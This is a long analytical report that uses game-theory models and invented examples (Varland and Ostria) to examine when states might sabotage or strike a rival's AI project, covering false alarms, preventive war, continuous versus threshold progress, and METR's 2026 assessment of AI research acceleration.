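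Varland would often do better to get a second opinion before striking. Suppose it has received one alarm, and a strike means a loss of 20 and defeat a loss of 100. A report from a second, independent agency of the same quality could raise the estimated chance that Ostria is near the threshold to 81%, or lower it back to 5%. If Varland could safely wait for this report, its expected loss would fall from 20 to about 10, because it would usually find that it didn't need to strike. It should wait unless a project near the threshold has more than about a 42% chance of crossing it before the report arrives.

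The speed of AI progress is therefore very important, because there is time to check an alarm if a project takes months to go from "near" to decisive, but not if it takes days. The second report also has to be independent of the first. If both agencies misunderstood the same stockpile of chips, two alarms are no more reliable than one. Analysts in one country who read the same sources and share the same theory of AI progress could also make the same mistake.

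Misjudging a rival's progress can also do harm without leading to an attack. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb. A government that overestimates a rival may therefore rush its own project, which gives the rival more reason for alarm.

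### What if the rival can hide its decision?

So far this report has treated Ostria's behavior as something Varland has to forecast, without considering Ostria's own choices. Ostria can decide whether to make a bid for dominance, and its decision will depend on whether it expects Varland to notice. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied a similar problem in *Known Unknowns* (2014) and illustrated it with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

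In one model, a state can invest in arms that will shift the balance of power in its favour. The arms take time to arrive, so its rival has a chance to attack first. If the rival can always see the investment, peace holds, because the first state knows that investing would provoke an attack before the arms were ready. If the state can hope to hide the investment, it may try to arm before its rival can respond, and a rival that understands this temptation may attack without firm evidence.

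Here is how this could work for AI, using invented numbers. Suppose Ostria would lose 10 by making a secret bid for dominance and gain 100 if the bid succeeded. A strike by Varland would stop any bid, and Ostria would lose 20 from the strike whether or not it had made one. As before, Varland loses 20 if it strikes and 100 if it is defeated. Varland's spies detect half of all bids and never report a bid that isn't there. Varland will certainly strike if they detect one, but it also has to decide whether to strike if they find nothing.

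If Varland never struck without evidence, a bid would give Ostria an even chance of success and an average gain of 30. Ostria would then always bid, and Varland could no longer be reassured when its spies found nothing. But if Varland always struck, Ostria would have no reason to bid, and Varland's attacks would serve no purpose. In equilibrium, where neither state can do better by changing only its own behaviour, Ostria bids one-third of the time, and Varland attacks three-quarters of the time when it has seen no evidence.

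Four out of five of these attacks without evidence hit a state that had made no bid. Varland attacks because a bid would probably look the same as no bid until it was too late. The mistakes don't come from carelessness or from false alarms, which its spies have never raised.

Debs and Monteiro also find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that aren't arming. The example with Ostria and Varland gives the same result. If a strike cost Varland only 10, nine out of ten attacks without evidence would be mistaken. Varland would be willing to attack on a slighter suspicion, so Ostria would make bids less often and Varland would have fewer real ones to hit. Improvements in sabotage could therefore make mistakes more common. Better detection has the opposite effect. Once Varland could detect at least 75% of bids, Ostria would no longer find them worthwhile, and Varland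 would have no reason to attack.

AI fits this model imperfectly, and one of the differences makes the problem worse. Ostria can only reassure Varland by holding back if holding back looks different from ordinary research. Abecassis notes that a new AI model can get better at automating AI research without being aimed at it, because general improvements in programming help with that too. Private companies might also take Ostria close to the threshold without a government decision that Varland's spies could detect. On the other hand, the example assumes that a strike stops the bid for good. A real strike might only delay it, and Varland should be less willing to strike for a delay of a few months.

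In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model two states bargaining over time, where the first can invest in nuclear weapons and the second has imperfect information about its efforts and progress. Broadly, the second state can tolerate a programme it believes is far from success, but it has more reason to attack as it comes to believe success is close. Because it has to act on an estimate, it may attack a programme that is less advanced than it thought, or leave one alone for too long.

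The effect of the earlier alarm depends on how likely Varland already thought it was that Ostria was near. Suppose Varland will strike if it puts that chance above 20%. Early in Ostria's project, Varland puts it at 1%. A single alarm raises it only to 8%, so Varland waits, though a second alarm in a row would raise it to 45%. Some years later, Varland starts from 5%, and one alarm is enough to make it strike, as it would be from any starting belief above about 2.7%.

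False alarms also accumulate. If the agency reports once a month and its errors are independent, a project that is harmless all year has a 72% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Varland can ignore most of these while it thinks the threshold is far away. If AI progresses quickly, however, that period will be short and may end before Varland has learned how often its agency is wrong.

### The fear that the other side will strike first

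A government may also attack because it expects to be attacked. Arnold describes the reasoning: if the other side thinks we are close to superintelligence, it will attack and we will lose, so we must attack first. Both sides can reason like this, and each can see that the other might. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a state could try to protect its AI projects by striking the forces that threaten them, but that this would carry a serious risk of escalation.

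Varland and Ostria could go to war even if Ostria's project were harmless and both governments preferred peace. This could happen if Varland misjudged Ostria's progress, or if Ostria feared that Varland would. Thomas Schelling explained the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

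Suppose each state would suffer these losses from waiting or attacking:

| | The rival waits | The rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 0 | 100 |
| **You attack** | 20 | 60 |

If both governments are confident of peace, both should wait. But if Varland thinks the chance of an Ostrian attack is more than one in three, it should attack too, because the worst outcome for either country is to wait while the other attacks. The same cutoff applies to Ostria.

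*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, 2010) studies what happens to this kind of peace when the two sides have slightly different information. Even small doubts about what the other side has seen can matter. Suppose both governments receive private reports about how dangerous the situation is, and Varland's is just alarming enough to make it consider an attack. Ostria's report is equally likely to be a little more alarming or a little less. If Ostria uses the same cutoff, Varland should see about an even chance that Ostria will attack. That is more than one in three, so Varland should attack, and so should Ostria. Peace would have been possible if both had been sure of what the other knew.

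In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, bigger arsenals always help to keep the peace if both sides have the same information. If their information differs, bigger arsenals can make peace easier or harder to maintain. They make war more damaging, which discourages attacks for gain, but they can also make it more dangerous to be the side that waits. Tools for sabotaging AI could have both effects too.

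Whether doubt leads to an attack depends on how much a state would lose by letting its rival go first. If a state that waited and was attacked would lose 70 instead of 100, it should attack only if it thought there was more than a two-in-three chance that its rival would. An even chance would no longer be enough, so peace would hold despite the doubt. This supports the approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can survive the transition to AGI however the race goes.

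AI could make it harder for states to judge each other's strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two states could both expect to win a war. One of them might also not know that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its forces. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI may never make a disarming first strike possible, but warn that fear of one could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis.

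This logic applies only partly to AI research, because Schelling was writing about surprise attacks, where the side that moves first can disarm the other. Destroying a rival's data centres would leave its nuclear weapons untouched. The danger of waiting is much greater if leaders believe that a lead in AI will soon let one side neutralise the other's deterrent.

### What do leaders believe?

Governments' beliefs about AI therefore affect these calculations at least as much as the quality of their intelligence on rivals. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its military if its rival is already insecure. He admits that the American government has fairly little influence here, because companies and individuals have strong reasons to make large promises to investors. In the false-alarm example, those promises increase the loss that a rival expects from coming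 second, so an alarm it would otherwise have ignored may be enough to justify an attack.

In *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Jack Clark (2025) worries that leaders who understand how powerful AI may become are more likely to attack someone over it, even though that understanding also lets them prepare. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a related argument against racing. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, then the beliefs that might lead the United States to race also imply a greater risk of war between great powers.

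The MAIM proposal's threat of sabotage deters only if governments believe that a rival's AI could ruin them. But a government that believes this strongly enough will also be willing to attack on weak evidence.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made the risk of mistaken attacks one of their main criticisms of MAIM in a 2025 commentary. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their argument that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. If governments adopted the policy anyway, each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

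They also argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. These two criticisms are in some tension, because if governments would never carry out the threat, MAIM would neither deter anyone nor cause premature attacks. Both could still be right about different kinds of attack. A government might refuse to bomb data centres on doubtful intelligence but approve a cyberattack that it hoped nobody would trace.

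Deep uncertainty doesn't always encourage an attack. Abecassis thinks it "cuts both ways", towards caution or towards assuming the worst about a rival.

Which of these happens may depend on which disaster a leader has in mind. After the earlier alarm, Varland thinks there is a 32% chance that Ostria is near, so it should strike only if the harm from a strike is below 32. A leader who simply assumes that Ostria is near will accept any harm below 100. But a leader who assumes that a strike would certainly cause nuclear war will never attack. Leaders have had much longer to learn to fear nuclear war than to learn to fear AI, which probably favours restraint for now.

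Clark quotes a framework by Burdette and Demelash that combines these considerations into four variables: how the balance of power will shift, how well different kinds of preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last variable includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting. If leaders expect a war anyway, attacking now seems to add little to their losses.

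Leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think that change will be rapid and that the first country to adopt AGI will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. More resilient infrastructure would also discourage attacks by making them less effective.

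Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act while AGI is still hypothetical, whereas a state that already has AGI knows it is possible and might be able to use it to make an attack cheaper or more effective. That state could still misjudge how close its rival was to catching up, in which case the victim of a mistaken attack would be the country that was behind.

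Neither government shows much sign of being close to such an attack. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, with no disaster approaching. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States get there first. It could then copy the technology and try to make better use of it, and an attack could spoil that plan.

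Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China or the United States would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. This complacency is dangerous in other ways, but it makes preventive war less likely. They think a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

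All of this is reassuring about the present but much less so about the next few years, because it depends on leaders continuing to think of AI as an ordinary technology. A government could abandon that view quickly after an impressive demonstration or a change of leadership. It would then have to rely on intelligence agencies with little experience of judging a rival's AI when making decisions about war.

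### What did the CNAS report recommend?

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report attracted some alarming headlines in August 2026. One of its nine recommendations to American policymakers is that officials should rehearse, in a scenario exercise, how they might try to halt a Chinese AGI project and at what point.

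Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described Stokes's proposal as a plan to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". Stokes discusses cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before China has AGI. He wants American agencies to study whether such measures would be feasible and what intelligence they would need to justify them. It is fair to say he wants the government to consider military strikes, but he does not recommend carrying them out.

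His other recommendations include tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, opening diplomatic channels with China and with American allies, and preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Stealing the technology would let the United States respond to a Chinese breakthrough without destroying anything, although China might not be able to tell the theft from sabotage while it was under way.

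Stokes supposes only for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, though Wilkins also wrote that he assumes it is inevitable. Stokes does not think AGI would automatically give its owner geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn its technical abilities into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail. American officials who accepted this would have less to fear from coming second, and would need stronger evidence before they attacked.

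Stokes divides the choices facing the two governments into four successive phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. But he warns that these phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". Officials might then be unable to tell whether China was pursuing AGI, was on the cusp of it or already had it. A scenario exercise could show them what they would do in each phase, but they would still have to work out which phase they were in.

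## What changes if AI progress is continuous and has no finish line?

If no level of AI capability is decisive, Varland has to worry about how large Ostria's lead is and how fast it is growing. Delaney, who thinks superintelligence has no discrete threshold, considers China unlikely to be disempowered if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's, however advanced that becomes. On this view, a rival that falls far behind is in danger even if the leader never passes a special milestone.

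The danger also depends on the size of the advantage. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, with which the United States could get its way while sacrificing or risking almost nothing. If its advantage were only decisive, the United States might still leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from American growth and any surviving Chinese nuclear weapons could hit American cities.

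A lead in capability can grow even if the lead in time does not. Suppose Ostria's capability score is 70, Varland's is 60, and both gain five points a month, so Varland is two months behind. Suppose progress doubles in speed above a score of 70. Ostria will reach 90 in the two months that Varland needs to reach 70. The gap will have doubled to 20 points, though Varland will still be two months behind.

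### No last chance to act

Without a threshold, Varland loses very little by acting a month late, whereas with one it can lose everything. Suppose Varland loses 0.2 units a year in trade and influence for each point of Ostria's lead, and an act of sabotage that costs 10 units would permanently cut that lead by five points. The sabotage would save Varland one unit a year, while waiting would save it only half a unit a year in interest, at 5%. Varland should therefore act, but it loses only about 0.04 units for each month it delays.

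This calculation is the same on any date, so if the sabotage is worthwhile today, it will be just as worthwhile next year. If its drawbacks came to 30 units, it would never be worthwhile. Varland's government could put the attack off every month for a good reason, such as an election or a summit, and never carry it out. Each delay would matter little, but together they would leave Varland 10 units worse off.

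Varland does have a best moment to act if the harm grows faster than its rival's lead. Suppose a ten-point lead does Varland one unit of harm a year, and doubling the lead quadruples the harm. If sabotage itself does Varland 30 units of harm, it becomes worthwhile once the lead passes 17.5 points. But if the lead is growing by a point a month, Varland loses only about 0.15 units by acting six months late.

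Varland would also find it hard to defend an attack in public as preemption, because it would have to explain why it attacked a project only slightly further ahead than the month before. Ostria could exploit this by advancing in steps too small to provoke a response.

### How a growing lead can cause a war

Continuous progress can still lead to war if it shifts power quickly enough. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks why states fight even though war destroys things both sides want and some peaceful deal should leave both better off. One reason is that a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep its promises once it could get more by breaking them.

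Suppose Ostria and Varland share a new prize worth one unit every year, and each values next year's prize at nine-tenths of this year's. All the prizes are then worth 10 units today. Either state can fight for all of them, but a war would destroy a tenth of their value. Varland now has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected gain from a war is 4.5 units.

By next year, Ostria's lead in AI will have cut Varland's chance of winning a war to 20%. Ostria will then be able to get 7.2 units by fighting, so it will leave Varland at most 2.8, worth about 2.5 today. Even if Ostria hands over all of this year's prize to keep the peace, Varland gets only 3.5 units in total, so it attacks.

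Let *q* be the declining state's chance of winning now and *q′* its chance in the next period. Let δ be the discount factor, 0.9 in the example, and *f* the share of the prize that war destroys. Rearranging Powell's model shows that the declining state fights when

*q* − δ*q′* > (1 − δ) + *f* / (1 − *f*)

In the example, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.21. If Varland's chance fell from 50% to 20% in twenty equal yearly steps, the left side would be about 0.06 in the first year, so Varland would have no reason to attack.

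However, looking at one year at a time can miss a slower danger. In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2015) models shifts that continue over any number of periods and finds that a fairly slow but persistent shift can cause war, sometimes only after a delay. Suppose Varland's chance of winning falls to 35% in the first year and to 20% in the second. Neither fall is big enough to cause a war by itself. But Ostria could wait two years and then fight from a much stronger position, and that option is worth 5.8 units to it today. This leaves Varland at most 4.2 units, so it does better by attacking now.

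| Time for Varland's chance of winning to fall from 50% to 20% | Value to Varland of war now | Most that Varland can get from peace | Can peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.5 | 3.5 | No |
| Two years | 4.5 | 4.2 | No |
| Three years | 4.5 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Twenty years | 4.5 | 5.5 | Yes |

With these numbers, sabotage that stretched the shift from two years to three would make peace possible, which is one argument for limited attacks that slow a rival down. Even in the three-year case, peace would require Ostria to give Varland more than nine-tenths of the prize until the shift was complete.

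The result depends heavily on how destructive a war would be. Even if Varland's chance of winning were about to fall from 50% to zero within a year, it should keep the peace if a war would destroy more than about 29% of the prize. A destructive war is a bad option for Ostria too, so Ostria's threats are weaker and Varland can hold out for more of the prize. A nuclear war would destroy far more than 29%, so Powell's argument gives little reason to expect nuclear powers to go to war over a lead in AI, unless leaders think they can keep the war small.

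Sabotage is much less destructive than war, but it fits the model only loosely. In the model, a war permanently settles who gets the prize. Sabotage would usually leave Ostria able to recover, so it is worth less to Varland than winning a war.

In this example, both governments know exactly how strong they are and how strong they will become, so better intelligence would not prevent the war. Powell argues that explanations based on poor information give an odd account of some wars. In 1939, Britain moved towards war as it became more certain about Hitler's aims, because it realised it was unwilling to satisfy him.

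Powell also describes a separate reason to fight that could matter more in an endless race. A state may attack because defending itself forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Suppose Varland must spend 3 units a year to keep up with Ostria. At a discount rate of 5%, doing so forever is equivalent to spending 60 units today. A strike that costs 20 and has an even chance of ending the race for good lowers the expected total to 50, so it is worth trying. But most sabotage would only interrupt the race, and a strike that stops Ostria for a year saves Varland about 3 units at most.

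### Races without an end

Economists have modelled endless races between firms, though not to study sabotage. In Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004), two firms keep innovating, and their position depends only on how many more innovations one has made than the other. Effort improves a firm's chances, but luck plays a part. Hörner finds that the firms generally don't try hardest when they are level. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to put its rival out of reach. When it is behind, it invests to regain the lead, or at least to avoid being left behind for good.

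A race without a finish line can therefore still have something like a threshold, which is a lead so large that the leader becomes very hard to catch. It differs from a decisive level of capability because Varland can shrink Ostria's lead by improving its own AI, however good Ostria's becomes.

If only the gap between Varland and Ostria matters, setting Ostria back by one innovation helps Varland as much as making one itself, so Varland would choose whichever cost less. Hörner's result then suggests that a follower would be most tempted to sabotage when it was about to fall too far behind to catch up, and that a leader might use sabotage to secure its lead. In a close race, both might concentrate on their own research.

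Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, find that the gap between two competing firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profit, after subtracting what they spend on the race. If a clear leader and a clear follower together earn more than two equals, the leader tends to pull away. The firms may also save effort once one is so far ahead that the race is effectively over. But Budd and colleagues find exceptions, including cases where the follower works harder even though every other influence favours the leader.

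In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) had volunteers play a game of this kind in a laboratory. Theory predicted that small changes to the rules would decide whether competition lasted or one side became entrenched as leader, but the players' strategies changed much less than predicted, and most versions of the game ended with an entrenched leader. A 2008 working paper of the same title reports that players invested most when they were close together, which is the opposite of what Hörner's model would suggest. If governments behaved like these players, the temptation to sabotage might be greatest in a close race.

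These results are weak evidence about how states would behave. The firms and players could only improve their own position, so none of them had to fear an attack or retaliation. A firm that gives up on catching its rival loses some profit but saves the cost of research, while a state that gives up still has to live with a stronger rival, and sabotage may be its only remaining way to narrow the gap. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete.

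A RAND model comes closer to the subject because it includes the profits that states make from AI before AGI arrives. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), two states choose between cautious and accelerated development. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and its arrival ends the game. If each state commits itself to one strategy, caution is stable when

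[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

Here *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and *A* and *B* are the payoffs from being first and second. A cautious state has a chance *x* of beating an accelerating rival, and *c* is the harm to both from the added risk if either accelerates. Until AGI arrives, a state receives *C* each round if both are cautious and *F* if it accelerates alone.

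Suppose being first is worth 100 units more than being second, a cautious state has a 30% chance of beating an accelerating rival, and the shared harm is 10. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, caution has to earn at least 10 units more per round than accelerating alone. The required difference falls to about 1.1 units if the chance is 10%, and to about 0.1 if it is 1%. As the finish line gets further away, the decision depends more on ordinary profits and less on being first.

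Abraham and colleagues' model does not cover continuous progress, because they define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI. Profits in each round depend only on what the states choose in that round, so a state cannot build up a lead, and the fear that drives Powell's model never arises. States in the model also cannot sabotage each other.

### Does AI progress look continuous in 2026?

AI progress looks continuous so far, but it has become faster. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of the leading AI companies. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent eleven weeks reviewing data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees.

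METR estimates that Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of a general index of AI capability was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

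When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. This uncertainty matters to a rival because a speed-up at one company would lengthen that company's lead in time, while a speed-up shared by every developer would not necessarily lengthen anyone's.

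METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the current speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, although other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

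In a race without a threshold, the leader's speed is one of the main things a rival needs to know. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and still could not say with confidence whether the company's progress had sped up slightly or nearly tripled in pace. A government that feared Anthropic's progress would therefore have trouble measuring it.

Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, and the dispute over it shows that a line on a continuous scale may mean little. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at least twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automated research must be a plausible cause.

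In August, Anthropic stated in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR (2026), in its review of the report, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

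In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The announcement was therefore not evidence of a sudden leap, and a government that attacked because of it would be acting on a forecast. AI that speeds up research by 2.03 times is also hardly more dangerous than AI that speeds it up by 1.97 times.

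Such forecasts still matter. In Powell's model, the declining state attacks because it expects to lose power, so a credible prediction of rapid progress could alarm a rival as much as measured progress would. Anthropic had its own reasons to tell investors and regulators what it expected, but foreign governments can read the same filing.

METR's wider tests of public models also show rapid and uneven progress. METR rates tasks by how long people take to do them, and in its original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. Models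 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Could automated research turn a small lead into a large one?

Under steady exponential growth, a modest delay can put a country at a large disadvantage. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a country six months behind can automate tasks about a third as long as the leader can. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same six-month lag limits it to tasks an eighth as long.

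Cotra argues that progress could soon become much faster than this. Better AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. If software accounted for half of earlier progress and computing power kept growing at the same rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up their work speeds up software by less. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of software improvement takes nine times as much research labour.

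Cotra's range for this figure is about four to nine, rising to roughly ten once she accounts for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about twelve times. If better AI speeds up researchers further, and they then build still better AI, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings in much the same way, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks. RSI (recursive self-improvement) is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion.

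The case for rapid acceleration is serious, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. But the extrapolation holds only if AI continues to raise researchers' productivity faster than new ideas become harder to find. Cotra's own reasoning implies that researchers need ever more help just to keep progress at its new pace. The weak results on tasks that need judgement are another reason for doubt, because choosing what to research next takes judgement.

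Faster progress alone would also not give the leader a lasting advantage. If Varland is two months behind on the same path, it will go through the same acceleration two months later. To stay ahead for good, Ostria would need to stop Varland from following. Delaney suggests that a state with a large enough lead could interfere with its rivals' AI development, which would make the leader the saboteur. A shortage of computing power could also hold a rival back, even if it had copied the leader's models.

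Delaney also thinks China might expect to keep up by stealing American models well into an intelligence explosion, which would leave it little reason to attack. Better security for those models would make theft harder, but could also persuade China that sabotage was the only way to keep up.

Continuous progress is reassuring only if it is slow enough for rivals to respond. With the numbers used for Powell's model, rivals can stay at peace if a shift in power takes twenty years, but not if the same shift happens within two. Automated research could speed up the shift that much without a sudden jump in capability. A government that expected this acceleration, but couldn't tell when it would begin, would again have to act on a hazard rate, this time for the acceleration's start.

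## Does uncertainty produce constant low-level disruption?

Uncertainty about the threshold can make it worthwhile to continually disrupt a rival's AI project, but only if each operation is cheap, hard to trace and slows the rival by at least a month or two. Even a small risk of starting a war can make such operations a mistake.

### Limited attacks instead of war

Peter Schram, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, uses "hassling" to mean limited attacks that slow a rival's rise without full war. In *Hassling* (2021), he argues that such attacks can prevent a war, although scholars and officials often see them as destabilising because a misstep could start one.

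Schram's model builds on the same theory of bargaining and war as Powell's. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) sets out the standard version, in which a rising state offers a division of the prize in each period and a declining state accepts the offer or goes to war. Schram also lets the declining state hassle the rising one, which involves some loss but slows the shift in power.

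In the earlier example, sabotage that stretched the shift in power from two years to three made peace possible. War is worth 4.5 units to Varland, and with the slower shift, peace can be worth up to about 4.75. The sabotage therefore prevents a war if it reduces Varland's payoff by less than about a quarter of a unit.

More generally, let *W* be the value of war to the declining state, and *M* the most it can get from peace if it leaves its rival alone. Let *N* be the most it can get from peace if it hassles, before subtracting the cost of hassling, *k*. Hassling can replace war when

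*M* < *W* < *N* − *k*

If *M* is greater than *W*, the two states can have peace without any attacks. If *N* − *k* is less than *W*, hassling is too weak or takes too many resources, so the declining state goes to war anyway.

Under this kind of peace, Varland spends resources on its operations and Ostria's project runs late. Schram calls such an outcome an inefficient peace, because the states avoid war but still waste some of what they could have shared. Ostria may still have good reason to accept this peace, since it would lose more in a war. In Liu and Wen's own model, a rising state deliberately keeps trade barriers that make it poorer, because its rival is less likely to fight over a smaller market.

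Ostria may fail to end the hassling by paying Varland, because Varland cannot bind itself to stop once it has taken the payment. Schram shows this in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on counterinsurgency and grey zone conflict* (2017). In another of the thesis's models, no peaceful deal would leave both states better off, because hassling also weakens the target for any later war.

Hassling prevents war only if the declining state is reasonably good at it. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) gives an example in which a state that must either accept a rival's move or fight over it will always fight. If the state can also hassle, a capable one does so, because its payoff is 0.3 from hassling and 0.2 from war. A less capable one still fights, because its payoff is only 0.05 from hassling and 0.1 from war.

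*Hassling as Money Burning* offers a different explanation for attacks that settle nothing. It argues that if the two sides would keep hassling each other even after a war, winning would be worth less, so both have less reason to start one. This explanation seems less relevant to AI, where the main purpose of an attack would be to slow the rival down.

In the three-year example, both governments know exactly how fast power is shifting, so hassling can happen without uncertainty about a threshold. Uncertainty mostly affects how often it happens and when.

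### How much is a delay worth?

Suppose sabotage can only freeze Ostria's project for *D* years, after which the danger resumes where it left off. If the hazard rate *h* is constant and Varland never acts, its expected loss in today's terms is *hL* / (*h* + *r*), where *L* is the loss from defeat and *r* the discount rate. The freeze postpones all of that danger by *D* years, which makes it smaller in today's terms by a factor of e^(−*rD*). The delay is therefore worth

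(1 − e^(−*rD*)) × *hL* / (*h* + *r*)

The table uses a discount rate of 5% and a hazard of 10% a year, with invented costs for the two operations.

| Operation | Cost | Value if defeat means a loss of 100 | Value if defeat means a loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert operation, three-month delay | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8.3 |
| Open attack, two-year delay | 20 | 6.3 | 63 |

If defeat means a loss of 100, only the covert operation is worthwhile. The open attack would not be, however dangerous the project was, because postponing even a certain and immediate loss of 100 by two years is worth only 9.5. If defeat means a loss of 1,000, both are worthwhile. But if Varland can repeat the covert operation, eight in a row will gain the same two years for less than 4 units, so it doesn't need the open attack.

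If Varland knew when Ostria would cross the threshold, it could save its operations until shortly before that date, because a three-month freeze would delay the crossing by three months whenever it took place. If the date is random, Ostria may cross the threshold while Varland waits, so Varland should carry out any worthwhile operation now. When the project restarts three months later, the calculation is the same, and Varland should act again. By keeping this up forever, Varland would lose about 40 units but avoid an expected loss of 67.

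This is the constant disruption that the first prediction describes. It doesn't depend on any milestone in Ostria's research, but it requires a fairly high hazard. With a loss of 100 from defeat, the covert operation is worthwhile only if the hazard is above about 3.4% a year. A strike that permanently ended the danger would be worthwhile above 1.25% a year, even if it cost forty times as much as the covert operation.

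Delay is worth so little here because Varland does nothing with the extra time. Ostria still crosses the threshold eventually, and Varland gains only because it cares less about distant losses than near ones. A government gains much from sabotage only if it uses the delay.

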